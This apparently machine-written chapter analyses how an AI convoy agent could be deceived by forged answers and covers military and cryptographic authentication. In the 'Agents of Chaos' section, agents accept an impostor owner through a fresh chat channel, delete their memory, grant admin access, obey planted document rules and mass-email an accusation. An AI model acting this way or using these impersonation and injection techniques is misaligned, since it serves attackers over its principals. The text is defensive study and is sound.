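| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt guard | 27.0% | 37.3% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tool filter | 23.9% | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, none | 24.3% | 82.8% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt guard | 12.3% | 34.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool filter | 19.3% | 56.0% | 68.8% |

The prompt guard halved successful attacks in replies to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also cut the share of tasks completed after an honest reply from 78.7% to 43.0%. A brigade could hardly accept that drop, because an enemy would get many of the benefits of jamming without having to jam anything. Siegel explains that the answer and the hostile instruction are often in the same message, so a filter can't reliably remove one without damaging the other.

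The tool filter does less harm, and it could stop the convoy agent from sending its schedule to a stranger if the agent never needs to write to outside addresses. It can't stop a false "go", because it has to allow the dispatch tool, which the agent would use whether the bridge is safe or mined. Restricting replies to a choice among listed interpretations would leave less room for added instructions, but an enemy could still choose the wrong one.

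The staff may not notice a successful attack either. Language models labeled the agents' behavior, and by those labels many agents completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal. Even agents that asked for exactly the missing detail often obeyed the added instruction. In the convoy's case, ten trucks might cross the river on time while the agent also sends their return route to the enemy.

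### How far the results carry over

All of this evidence comes from civilian office tasks, each with one missing detail and one round of questions. Sehwag and colleagues expect real conversations, which are longer and less orderly, to give attackers more openings. They also didn't study attackers who adapt to what the agent does. An enemy that watches a brigade's convoys for weeks could adapt, although it would get far fewer tries than a researcher with a copy of the model.

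In other ways, the figures may be too high for a military agent. Many of the attackers' goals, such as booking an expensive hotel in Paris, had nothing to do with the user's task, but the office agents had the tools to carry them out. A brigade could give its convoy agent far fewer tools. ASPI also measures only what the agent does once the hostile text has reached the reply, and doesn't estimate how often an enemy could get it there.

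Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of OpenAI's own attacks through third-party content. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection.

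OpenAI's account of these tests doesn't mention replies to an agent's own questions, and a model that resists ordinary attacks won't necessarily resist attacks in those replies. In ASPI, GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in fetched data but obeyed 12.0% of those in replies. GPT-5.5 obeyed 4.9% of the attacks in replies, so newer models may well be improving on this as well. A military would still need to test that resistance before relying on it for a convoy.

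### Agents that accepted a false owner

ASPI leaves open whether an agent can tell who is answering. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) examined this with six agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email and a computer of its own. Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

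One researcher changed a chat account's display name to the name of an agent's owner. The agent detected in their existing channel that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to report a false emergency, and the agent emailed an accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

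A convoy agent changes channels too, for example when jamming forces it onto a backup radio. If it identifies senders by name and tone, and its suspicion of a sender doesn't carry over to the backup, an enemy could jam the main link and impersonate friendly forces on the backup.

Two other agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that a thief had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the chat account that the thief supposedly controlled, and a thief would have given the same reassuring answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, although both relied on that same account. They rejected every other form of proof, so an owner who had really lost the accounts could not have convinced them. It would be just as useless for the brigade to call a suspect radio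 and ask whether the enemy had captured it.

Another case resembles the honest officer with the planted log entry. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for its chat server, and the agent saved a link to the document. The researcher still had editing access and later added new rules. The agent obeyed them, removed people from the server and, without being asked, shared the link with another agent. An enemy could exploit a shared list of safe bridges in the same way if the agent checks it once and trusts it from then on.

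The agents resisted some attacks. In a series of tests, one agent rejected commands hidden in coded text, commands in a picture, and more than 14 variations of fake administrator labels. Several researchers also failed to pass as an owner before one succeeded. The successful attacks mostly used ordinary conversation with a plausible name or a sense of urgency.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents have no reliable way to tell whom they serve, and tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. Their cases show that these failures can happen, but don't measure how often they do. The software was at an early stage, and the agents could do far more than a sensible brigade would allow. But any agent that infers a sender's identity from the text of a conversation has the same weakness.

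### When asking is still worthwhile

The p × L rule assumed that the answer would be right. To allow for an enemy, let f be the chance that the agent acts on a false answer the enemy has forged or planted, and let M be the loss if it does. Acting at once has an expected loss of p × L, while asking now has an expected loss of C + f × M. The agent should therefore ask when

p × L is greater than C + f × M

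In the earlier convoy example, L is 100 truck-hours and C is 5. Suppose M is 200, twice L, because an enemy picks the most damaging answer, whereas an honest mistake may be harmless. If f is 0.02, the right side is 5 + 4 = 9, so the threshold for p rises from 0.05 to 0.09.

| Chance of acting on a false answer (f) | Ask only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 |
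| 0.225 | 0.50 |
| 0.475 | 1.00 |

Once f reaches 0.475, asking is never worthwhile, however unsure the agent is. In practice the limit is often lower. If an order has only two readings, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so p can't be above 0.5, and asking stops being worthwhile at f = 0.225.

The chance f depends on how often a hostile answer reaches the agent and how often the agent then obeys. Suppose the enemy gets a hostile answer through 5% of the time. If the agent obeyed as often as Gemini 3 Flash did in ASPI's replies, f would be about 0.018 and the threshold about 0.09. If it obeyed as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, the threshold would be 0.05 for answers through a question tool and 0.11 for answers as user messages. For a bare "go" that the agent always obeys, the threshold would be 0.15. The models' rates come from office work, so they can't set a real threshold,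 but they show how much the choice of model and channel could matter.

An average value of f can be misleading, because the enemy doesn't forge answers at random. If 2 of the 100 answers an agent receives are false, f is 0.02 overall. But if both false answers are about a bridge the enemy is watching, and the agent asked only 10 questions about that bridge, f is 0.2 for those questions and the threshold is 0.45.

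The benefit of asking also shrinks as models get better at understanding their orders. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to stop for the user's approval. In simulated office work, the policy cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Those tests involved confusing instructions and permissions, not forged approvals. If a better model lowers the convoy agent's p to 0.06, asking saves only one truck-hour on average, and an f of 0.005 cancels that saving.

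Letting the agent raise its own threshold whenever it suspects forgery would be risky, because an enemy could send a few clumsy forgeries meant to be caught. If the agent then raised its estimate of f to 0.10, it would ask only when p was above 0.25, so it would drive on despite stronger signs of danger than before.

Sometimes the agent should wait rather than act or ask. Suppose p is 0.3, f is 0.2, and an engineer can reach the lead truck in two hours to report in person. Acting at once would lose 30 truck-hours on average, and asking by radio would lose 45. Waiting for the engineer would lose 20 truck-hours, because ten trucks would each be delayed two hours.

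Most convoys can't wait two hours for every doubt, so the brigade has to reduce f or M. Checking who sent an answer reduces only the part of f that comes from impostors. If f is 0.02, with 0.015 coming from impostors and 0.005 from honest officers relying on planted material, a perfect check of the sender would lower the threshold from 0.09 to 0.06.

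## Authenticating orders

Armies forged each other's radio orders long before AI agents existed. Two cases from the Second World War show what can happen when a receiver has no good way to check the sender or ignores the result of a check.

### False voices and missing checks

In Operation Corona, the British Royal Air Force (RAF) had fluent German speakers, many of them Jewish refugees, pose on the radio as the officers who directed German night fighters. The impostors countermanded real orders, sending pilots to the wrong place or telling them to land at once. The RAF first tried this during a raid on Kassel on the night of October 22, 1943. The Germans responded by replacing their male controllers with women, and the RAF then used German-speaking members of its women's service.

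It is hard to say how much Corona achieved, because the RAF was also jamming the fighters' radio frequencies. The RAF still lost 43 of the 569 bombers it sent to Kassel that night. The Germans could use a woman's voice as a check only until the British found women who spoke German. A useful check has to depend on something the enemy can't copy, and a voice is not much better than the display name that fooled one of the OpenClaw agents.

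Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent operatives into occupied Europe, had a better check. Its radio operators put deliberate errors into their messages, and only the operator and SOE knew which ones. If the errors were missing, either an impostor was sending or the operator was being forced to send. After the Germans captured Huub Lauwers in the Netherlands in March 1942 and made him transmit, he left out both his checks and even inserted the letters CAU and GHT. SOE still accepted the messages as genuine and kept sending people and weapons, which the Germans seized on arrival. In the operation, known as the Englandspiel ("England game"), the Germans captured 54 operatives, 50 of whom died.

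Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, unlike those from hunted operators in other countries. By his own account, he sent one Dutch operator a deliberately garbled message that only an expert codebreaker could have read, and got a reply. Marks reported his suspicions in January 1943, but months passed before anyone acted. SOE's checks had given the right warning from the start, but London did not change what it did when a check was missing.

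The US Army uses the term imitative deception for an enemy entering a radio net while posing as a friendly station. In training material from the 1980s, it warned soldiers that attempts would seem authentic and that a successful one could be far more disastrous than jamming, for example by luring a unit into an ambush. It taught authentication as the most effective defense. In one list, it told operators to authenticate every transmission, while in another it named ten situations for authentication, such as canceling a message or giving directions that affect the tactical situation. Authenticating only in those situations was probably more realistic for soldiers who had to look up each reply in a printed table, but software can check every message in a fraction of a second.

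### Checking one order step by step

Suppose the duty officer answers the convoy agent's question about the bridge with "wait for the engineers". The officer's terminal adds a serial number, an expiry time, the convoy's name and the officer's role. It then protects the whole message in one of two ways.

A message authentication code is a short string of bits calculated from the message and a secret key that the terminal and the truck share. The terminal sends the code with the message. The truck repeats the calculation and compares its result with the code it received. If an enemy has changed "wait" to "go", the two won't match, and the enemy can't work out the right code without the key.

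A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The terminal signs orders with a private key that never leaves it, and the truck checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who captures the truck can't forge orders as they could with a shared key, because the public key can't produce signatures. But signatures are longer than authentication codes. At 100 bits per second, the speed of the well-protected radio link in the jamming example, a 64-bit authentication code takes 0.64 seconds to send, while a common modern signature of 768 bits takes almost eight seconds.

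When the message arrives, the truck's software should go through these steps:

1. Check the code or signature, and discard the message if it is wrong.
2. Check that the serial number is higher than the last one accepted.
3. Check that the message has not expired.
4. Check that it names this convoy, so that an enemy can't redirect an order meant for another one.
5. Check that the sender's role allows this order. The brigade might let the duty officer hold a convoy but require the commander to send one across the river.

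An ordinary program should do all of this before the message reaches the language model, because an impostor may be able to persuade the model to skip a check but can't persuade a program that compares two numbers.

### Old messages and late ones

A correct code shows that a message is genuine but not that it is new. *Protocols*, another chapter of Ross Anderson's security textbook, describes how thieves in the 1990s recorded the signal from a remote car key and replayed it after the owner had left. Manufacturers doubled the code's length from 16 bits to 32, but this did not stop replay because each car still had only one or two codes.

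The usual remedy is a nonce, a value that the sender uses only once. It can be a random number, a counter or a timestamp. The receiver has to store every old nonce if they are random numbers. An early prepaid electricity meter in South Africa stored only the last one, so a customer could buy two cheap tickets and enter them alternately for as long as they liked. A counter, like the serial number in the convoy example, is easier because the truck has to store only one value. The truck should accept gaps in the count, since jamming will destroy some messages. If the officer sends three copies of an answer to get through the jamming, the truck acts on the first to arrive and ignores the rest.

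A counter doesn't stop an enemy that records a "go" while jamming the truck's receiver, then mines the far bank and plays the recording. The truck hasn't received that serial number before, so it accepts the order. The expiry time that guards against ordinary delays also helps, if the truck's clock is right. If the clock is set by satellite navigation, an enemy that can forge those signals might turn it back. The truck therefore needs a clock of its own, though a cheap one that drifts by a few seconds a day is accurate enough. The agent can also put a random number in its question and refuse any answer that doesn't repeat it.

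### How long the code should be

An enemy without the key can still guess the code. If the code has n bits, each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right, and the chance that at least one of k guesses succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^k.

| Length of code | Possible codes | Chance of success in 1,000 tries | Chance of success in a million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 1.5% | Almost certain |
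| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 4,300 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 1 in 18 quadrillion | 1 in 18 trillion |

Lengthening the code from 16 bits to 64 adds about half a second to transmission on the slow link, which seems well worth it. A short code is even weaker when there are many receivers. According to *Protocols*, a device that tried ten 16-bit codes a second would take just under an hour on average to open a particular car, but less than a minute to open one of a hundred cars in a parking lot. A brigade with a hundred trucks has the same problem if the enemy doesn't care which truck it deceives.

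With a 64-bit code, the truck can safely keep listening after it receives wrong codes, and report them. If it stopped listening after five wrong codes, as a bank machine keeps a card after several wrong PINs, an enemy could cut it off by sending five bad messages, which is easier than jamming it for hours.

A long authentication code doesn't help if an enemy can alter the message without invalidating the code. *Nuclear Command and Control*, from the same textbook, gives an example. A commander sends one of two orders as a three-digit number, with even numbers for one order and odd numbers for the other. A genuine number leaves a secret remainder when divided by 337. An enemy that doesn't know the remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. But if it intercepts a genuine 012, it can add 337 and send 349 instead. That number leaves the same remainder but is odd, so it is a valid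 message giving the other order. A sound authentication code prevents this by changing unpredictably when any part of the message changes.

### Accepting a false order or rejecting a true one

Stricter checks block more false orders but also more genuine ones, for example when a key is out of date or a second officer is asleep. Nuclear forces have dealt with this problem for longer than anyone else, and much of that history is public.

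In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for about 7,000 American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had described an airfield in Germany where a foreign pilot sat in an armed bomber, guarded by one 18-year-old American with a carbine. Accounts differ about the main worry. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the government told Congress that the locks would protect the weapons from foreigners, but Wiesner worried most about unauthorized use by American officers. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, traces the order to distrust of host countries and fear that Warsaw Pact troops would overrun the bases. It adds that senior generals resisted the locks partly because they saw them as a sign that Kennedy distrusted the military.

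Locks can also block a genuine order if somebody lacks the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people responsible for launching the missiles disabled a check because they feared delay more than a false order. A brigade whose convoys keep stopping over faulty codes might well disable its checks too.

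Britain worried that under the American approach a surprise attack could kill everyone with authority to release its submarines' weapons. Its missile submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes that the boat's officers control, along with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire. This makes a justified launch less likely to fail, but it relies much more on the people on board.

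Requiring more than one person to approve an order is the best-known way to reduce the risk of a false one. Two officers must each turn a key to launch an American land-based missile. The effect on the two kinds of error depends on the exact rule. Suppose an officer wrongly approves 2% of bad requests and can't be reached in time for 10% of good ones.

| Who must approve | Bad requests approved | Good requests that fail |
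|---|---|---|
| One officer | 2% | 10% |
| Both of two officers | 0.04% | 19% |
| Either of two officers | 4% | 1% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.12% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three officers to authenticate an order does better in both columns than relying on one, but it requires two more officers. In 1979, George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a way to build such a rule into the key itself. For example, suppose the key is 40, and a line starts at 40 and rises by 7 at each step. The three officers receive the next three values, 47, 54 and 61. Any two of them can work out the slope and trace the line back to 40. An officer who knows only 47 can't work out the key, because a line through that point could start anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps a single value from giving any clue to the key.

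The table assumes that the officers make their mistakes independently, which is often untrue. In 2007, a US Air Force crew flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and for 36 hours nobody knew they were missing. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the error. The handlers' schedule was out of date, the ground crew didn't look through the glass portholes, and nobody at the control center checked the numbers that the driver called in. People often check less carefully when they know that others will check too. A second duty officer who sees that a colleague has already approved a crossing may also be less careful, so it is better to ask each officer separately.

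For the convoy, accepting a false "go" is worse than rejecting a true one, because the trucks may drive onto a mined bridge instead of just losing time. With "wait", rejecting a true order is usually worse than accepting a false one. Even so, the agent shouldn't obey a "wait" that fails authentication, or an enemy could stop every convoy with a radio and a few words. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to treat the message like any other unconfirmed report about the bridge, and take a second look with a drone or contact the officer another way.

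### Captured keys and coerced senders

The brigade can limit the damage from a captured radio by giving each truck its own key. As *Protocols* explains, headquarters can compute each device's key by encrypting the device's serial number with a master key that never leaves the building. Anyone who extracts one device's key can then imitate only that device. Volkswagen instead used the same master keys in millions of cars, and researchers found them in 23 models.

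If each truck has its own key, an enemy who captures a truck's radio can pose only as that truck and send the duty officer false reports or questions. Capturing the duty officer's terminal is far worse, because it can send orders to every convoy. The terminal should have the best protection, even though the trucks are closer to the enemy.

Once the brigade notices a loss, it can revoke the key by telling everybody to stop accepting it. But an enemy with a captured terminal will try to jam that message, and trucks that miss it will go on obeying the terminal. Keys that expire every midnight limit the problem. If the capture happens at a random time of day, the keys stay useful for 12 hours on average. Trucks that are out of contact at midnight then need the next day's keys in advance, and if they carry a week's supply, a captured truck gives the enemy up to a week of working keys. Revocation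 messages also need authentication, or the enemy could send false ones to cut the brigade off from its trucks.

None of this helps if the enemy has captured the duty officer and forces them to send the order. SOE's missing errors were a duress code, a hidden sign that the sender is acting under force. London may have ignored them partly because tired operators sometimes forgot their checks. Suppose that free operators leave out the check in 5% of messages, captured operators leave it out in 90%, and 1% of operators are captives. After one message without the check, the chance that the operator is a captive is about 15%. After two in a row it is 77%, and after three it is 98%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation wouldn't work for a free operator who never remembers the check. Still, London could reasonably have blamed carelessness for the first omission, but not for months of omissions.

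How the receiver reacts also matters. In June 1943, the Germans captured Gilbert Norman, an SOE radio operator in France, and sent London a message in his name without the secret "true check". London replied by scolding Norman for forgetting it. The Germans learned from this that the check existed, and they soon pressured Norman into revealing it. In 1944, another captured operator, Lionel Lee, misled the Germans about the format of his messages, and this time SOE recognized the messages sent in his name as false, though the Germans still executed Lee and the two colleagues captured with him.

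The duty officer's terminal could accept two PINs, one for normal use and one for duress. The duress PIN would send a normal-looking order with a hidden mark in the encrypted part. The agent would acknowledge the order as usual, drive toward the river, and alert the brigade commander on another channel. The captors might notice that the trucks never cross, but convoys are late for many reasons, so the officer would probably have some time. The agent's rule for handling such messages has to be secret, and the agent should apply it without transmitting its reasons by radio.

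### Orders from coalition partners

In a coalition, the agent may need to obey an allied officer. Signatures suit this better than shared keys, because each army can give its partners public keys without letting them forge its orders. But a valid signature from an allied captain doesn't prove that the captain has the authority to move a convoy. The partners have to agree on a list of roles and permissions, and on how quickly each must report a lost key. If one army takes two days to report a loss, an enemy could use the captured key against the other armies' agents during that time.

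Partners may also use equipment of different ages. If the convoy agent has to accept an ally's older and weaker signatures, an enemy can attack the brigade by forging that ally's orders. *Protocols* describes a similar problem with bank cards. European banks moved to chip cards in the late 2000s, while American cash machines still read magnetic strips. Fraud on European cards rose for several years because criminals used clones in the United States. The convoy agent could still accept routine messages under the older system but require a second approval for anything as serious as a river crossing.

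### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the right key to sign this exact message. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity in an order such as "Move the convoys once the bridge is secure." It also doesn't show whether the sender was coerced, which a duress code can reveal only if the sender manages to use it.

Authentication also doesn't show that the order is sensible, since an honest officer may have relied on a log entry planted by the enemy. The nuclear system accepts a similar limit on purpose. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* describes an American launch order as a short, encrypted and authenticated message, and notes that a valid one must inevitably lead to a launch. According to War on the Rocks, American safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorized use before the president gives the order. They are not meant to stop a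 president who makes a bad decision.

Requiring several people to approve an order can help if each of them actually evaluates it. During the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Savitsky was the genuine commander, so authentication would not have stopped his order. But three senior officers had to agree to the launch, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

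A signature also can't make an order lawful. Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders, whoever gives them. If the agent receives a signed order to park ammunition trucks beside a hospital for cover, it should treat the signature only as proof of who sent the order. That proof still creates a record of who was responsible, as long as the brigade keeps control of its keys.

### Weaknesses in today's cryptography

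All these checks depend on mathematics that an enemy can't undo in practice. In December 2026, governments and AI companies announced that some of it is weaker than people had believed. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the US standards agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

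The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on December 3 that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't say which ones, or whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and called it "the domain of national security". But a brigade at war is in that domain, and its enemy may be a state with excellent mathematicians and its own AI models.

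*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. The companies' statement two days later confirmed weaknesses but didn't describe a practical attack. Only a small group of people can tell how close those weaknesses are to a practical attack, so it would be unwise to assume either that the convoy's signatures are worthless or that they will stay secure.

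The US National Security Agency (NSA) has told operators of the most sensitive American systems to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms faster. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that operators should list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they can't update. Digital signatures rely on public-key algorithms. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

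An enemy that collects messages now to read later threatens secrets more than orders. If it learns in 2035 how to forge a signature from 2026, it gains little, because the convoy's order expired years earlier. Keys that stay in use for decades are a greater danger, especially the key a truck uses to check its software updates. An enemy that could forge an update would not need to forge answers, because it could replace the program that checks them. Armies often keep vehicles and radios for thirty years, and if a truck's update key is fixed in a chip, changing it might require new hardware.

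Replacing cryptographic algorithms takes months to years, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). The NSA's steps include setting up new certificate authorities, which vouch for public keys, then reissuing certificates, re-signing software and updating firmware, and some steps can't begin until others are finished. The think tank welcomes the agency's urgency but calls it "slightly alarmist", and warns that rushing new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them would cause outages. In a convoy, such an outage would mean trucks rejecting genuine orders.

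The new algorithms may also need to be replaced. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system depended on it. Otto reports that a separate Anthropic result from late November weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards, but does not break either one in practice. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore treats the ability to replace algorithms as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. If a truck accepts either an old algorithm or a new one during the changeover, an enemy will use whichever it can break, so the truck should require both signatures on every important order.

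That is difficult by radio because the new signatures are long. The version of ML-DSA that the NSA requires produces signatures of about 4,600 bytes, which would take more than six minutes to send at 100 bits per second. Instead, the convoy could receive the day's secret keys by cable at the depot, authenticated with the long signatures, and then use 64-bit authentication codes on the road. The announcements don't rule out a weakness in such codes, but the advice to replace public-key algorithms suggests that the weakness is in those algorithms.

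The brigade could authenticate its shortest and most important answers with the one-time codes that nuclear command helped to develop. Each key protects a single message, and *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that no amount of computing power helps an enemy to forge a message. Better mathematics wouldn't help either, so the enemy could only succeed with a lucky guess. If a truck's agent asks 12 questions an hour around the clock and each answer uses up a 128-bit key, the truck needs less than 5 kilobytes of keys a day. Somebody has to deliver those keys by hand or cable and keep them from being copied, which is hard for a whole army but manageable for ten trucks that return to the same depot every night.

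## Challenge and reply, and how it can be defeated

Even a code that no enemy can forge doesn't show that the duty officer is still at the terminal. Suppose an intruder gets five minutes alone with the terminal, prepares a "go" message for every hour of the next day, and leaves. Each message will arrive with a valid code, a suitable serial number and an expiry time that hasn't passed. Anderson's *Protocols* describes a civilian version called the valet attack, in which a parking attendant with brief access to a car key records some codes and uses them later to steal the car.

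In challenge and reply, one side sends an unpredictable value, and the other must return something that only a holder of the right key can work out from it. Nobody can prepare the reply before receiving the challenge, so a correct reply shows that a key holder is present now. It doesn't show who that is, so an intruder who still has the terminal will pass. The challenge must also be random. If it were a simple counter, the intruder could collect replies to future challenges while holding the terminal and use them later.

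### A challenge on paper

The US military's DRYAD system uses a sheet of scrambled letters for challenge and reply. Every unit on a radio net has the same sheet, which is valid for a short time, such as six hours. The sheet has 25 rows, labeled A to Y, and each row contains those 25 letters in random order. Suppose a truck driver wants to check a caller who claims to be the duty officer.

1. The driver picks two letters at random, say A and B, and says "authenticate Alpha Bravo".
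2. The officer goes to row A and looks along it for the letter B.
3. The officer replies with the letter directly below that B. If it is Y, the reply is "Yankee".
4. The driver looks up the same letter and compares.

An impostor without the sheet has a 1 in 25 chance of guessing the reply. Two challenges in a row cut that to 1 in 625, but they use up the sheet twice as fast, because an eavesdropper learns one reply from each.

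The sheet holds at most 625 different challenges. If drivers make 12 checks an hour for six hours and choose their letters at random, an enemy that hears every check learns about 68 replies from single challenges, or 129 from double ones. By then an impostor's chance of passing has risen from 4% to about 14% with single challenges, and from 0.16% to about 6% with double ones. The drivers can prevent most of this increase by crossing off each challenge after use. At 12 double checks an hour, the challenges would then last 26 hours, far longer than the sheet's six-hour life.

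DRYAD's main weakness is that the reply isn't tied to the order that follows, and crossing off doesn't fix this. The reply "Yankee" shows only that somebody on the net has the sheet. An enemy can let the officer pass the check, jam the officer's "wait", and say "go" instead.

### The same check with a secret key

In the electronic version, each truck shares a secret key with the duty officer's terminal. The agent puts a nonce, here a random 64-bit number, in its question. When the officer answers, the terminal calculates a message code from the key and five other things:

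code = f(key; officer's name, truck's name, nonce, question, answer)

The terminal sends only the answer and the code, because the agent already knows everything else.

Such checks are common in civilian life, with mixed results. European cars have used a similar check between the key and the engine since 1995, but researchers or thieves broke all the main systems between 2005 and 2015, helped by weak ciphers and by short or carelessly managed cryptographic keys. The US Defense Department had better results with staff access cards, announcing in 2007 that authentication based on them had cut network intrusions by 46% in a year, although other defenses may have improved at the same time.

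The terminal can also include the officer's PIN in the calculation, as many password calculators issued by banks and companies do. A wrong PIN then produces a wrong code without any warning, so an enemy with a captured terminal would have to test PIN guesses on an agent, which would report the failures. Some bank devices, by contrast, let a robber check on the spot whether the victim has revealed the right PIN.

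### Passing the challenge to someone who knows the answer

An enemy can answer a challenge without knowing the secret by relaying the challenge to somebody who does and passing back the reply. The mathematician John Conway remarked that anyone can get at least a draw against a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once and relaying the moves between them. Car thieves similarly put one radio relay near the key in the owner's hall and another beside the keyless car, which unlocks as if the key were next to it.

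The best-known military example involves identification friend or foe (IFF), in which air defenses send a radio challenge to an approaching aircraft and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. A South African Air Force officer told Anderson how Cuban pilots beat such a system in the late 1980s, during the war in Angola and Namibia. Several MiG fighters waited in southern Angola until South African bombers were attacking a target there, then flew openly into the South African air defenses. The MiGs relayed each challenge to Angolan batteries, which transmitted it to one of the bombers. The bomber's reply traveled back the same way, and the MiGs got through and bombed a South African camp.

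The story of the "MIG-in-the-middle" may not be true. After Anderson published it, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency objected that the country's IFF equipment did not yet use cryptography, and that it was always off over enemy territory. If so, any trick must have been simpler. Others told Anderson that similar tricks had been significant in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The car thefts are better evidence that the method works.

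The enemy could attack the convoy by posing as the duty officer to the truck and as the truck to the duty officer. This defeats a DRYAD sheet. The enemy passes the driver's two letters to the real officer, gets the reply "Yankee", repeats it to the driver, and then gives its own order. It doesn't defeat the electronic version, because the code covers the officer's answer, so the enemy can only deliver what the officer really said.

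The code also has to cover the question. Otherwise the enemy could attach the agent's nonce to a question about a different bridge that really is safe, and collect a genuine "yes". The banks Anderson describes take the same precaution when a customer adds a new payee. The customer has to calculate a code from the last four digits of the payee's account number, so a thief can't easily reuse the code to pay someone else.

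### Bouncing the challenge back

In a reflection attack, the enemy gets the correct reply to a challenge from a nearby unit on the challenger's own side. In Anderson's example, a fighter challenges an enemy bomber. The bomber sends the same challenge to the fighter's wingman, gets a correct reply, and returns it as its own.

If all ten trucks used one key, an enemy posing as the duty officer could forward truck 4's challenge to truck 5 and send truck 5's reply back to truck 4. Separate keys prevent that, but the enemy could still send the challenge back to truck 4, as if the officer were checking the truck. If truck 4 answers, the enemy can return that answer as the officer's reply.

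The names in the code prevent both versions. Truck 4 accepts only a code made by the officer for truck 4, but a bounced challenge produces one made by a truck for the officer. The agent should also remember its own challenges and refuse to answer them. The names don't stop an enemy from relaying a challenge to the real officer, because the officer's reply contains the right names.

### Limits on distance and direction

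A relay takes time, and a radio signal can't travel faster than light. By timing the reply, the agent can work out how far away the key holder could be:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × (time until the reply − time the other device needs) ÷ 2

A reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that a key holder is within about 3,000 km. To be useful, the check has to time the reply in microseconds, each of which corresponds to 150 meters of distance.

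This is little help with the duty officer, who may be 20 km away and needs minutes to think. The agent could time an automatic reply from the terminal, but a relay station on the straight line between them would add almost no delay. The check would work much better at the bridge. According to *Protocols*, newer car keys can use ultra-wideband radio, which measures distance to within 10 cm at ranges of up to 150 meters. An engineer could carry a similar tag, and the lead truck could halt 100 meters from the bridge and check that the tag is there. If the enemy relayed the signal from a tag 5 km away, the reply would arrive at least 33 microseconds late. But the check only locates the tag, so an enemy that had captured it could leave it on a mined bridge.

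Narrow beams help too. *Electronic and Information Warfare* describes how NATO's Mark XII, an IFF system from the 1960s, sends its challenges through a focused antenna, which prevents reflection and makes relays much harder. Each reply has only 4 bits, because longer messages would make the radar less accurate, so the system sends 12 to 20 challenges in a row. An impostor has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing one reply, but only about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of guessing twelve. A truck could use a narrow beam when it halts, if it knows where to point the antenna, but it would keep losing the link while driving on a winding road.

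### Why the challenge needs a check too

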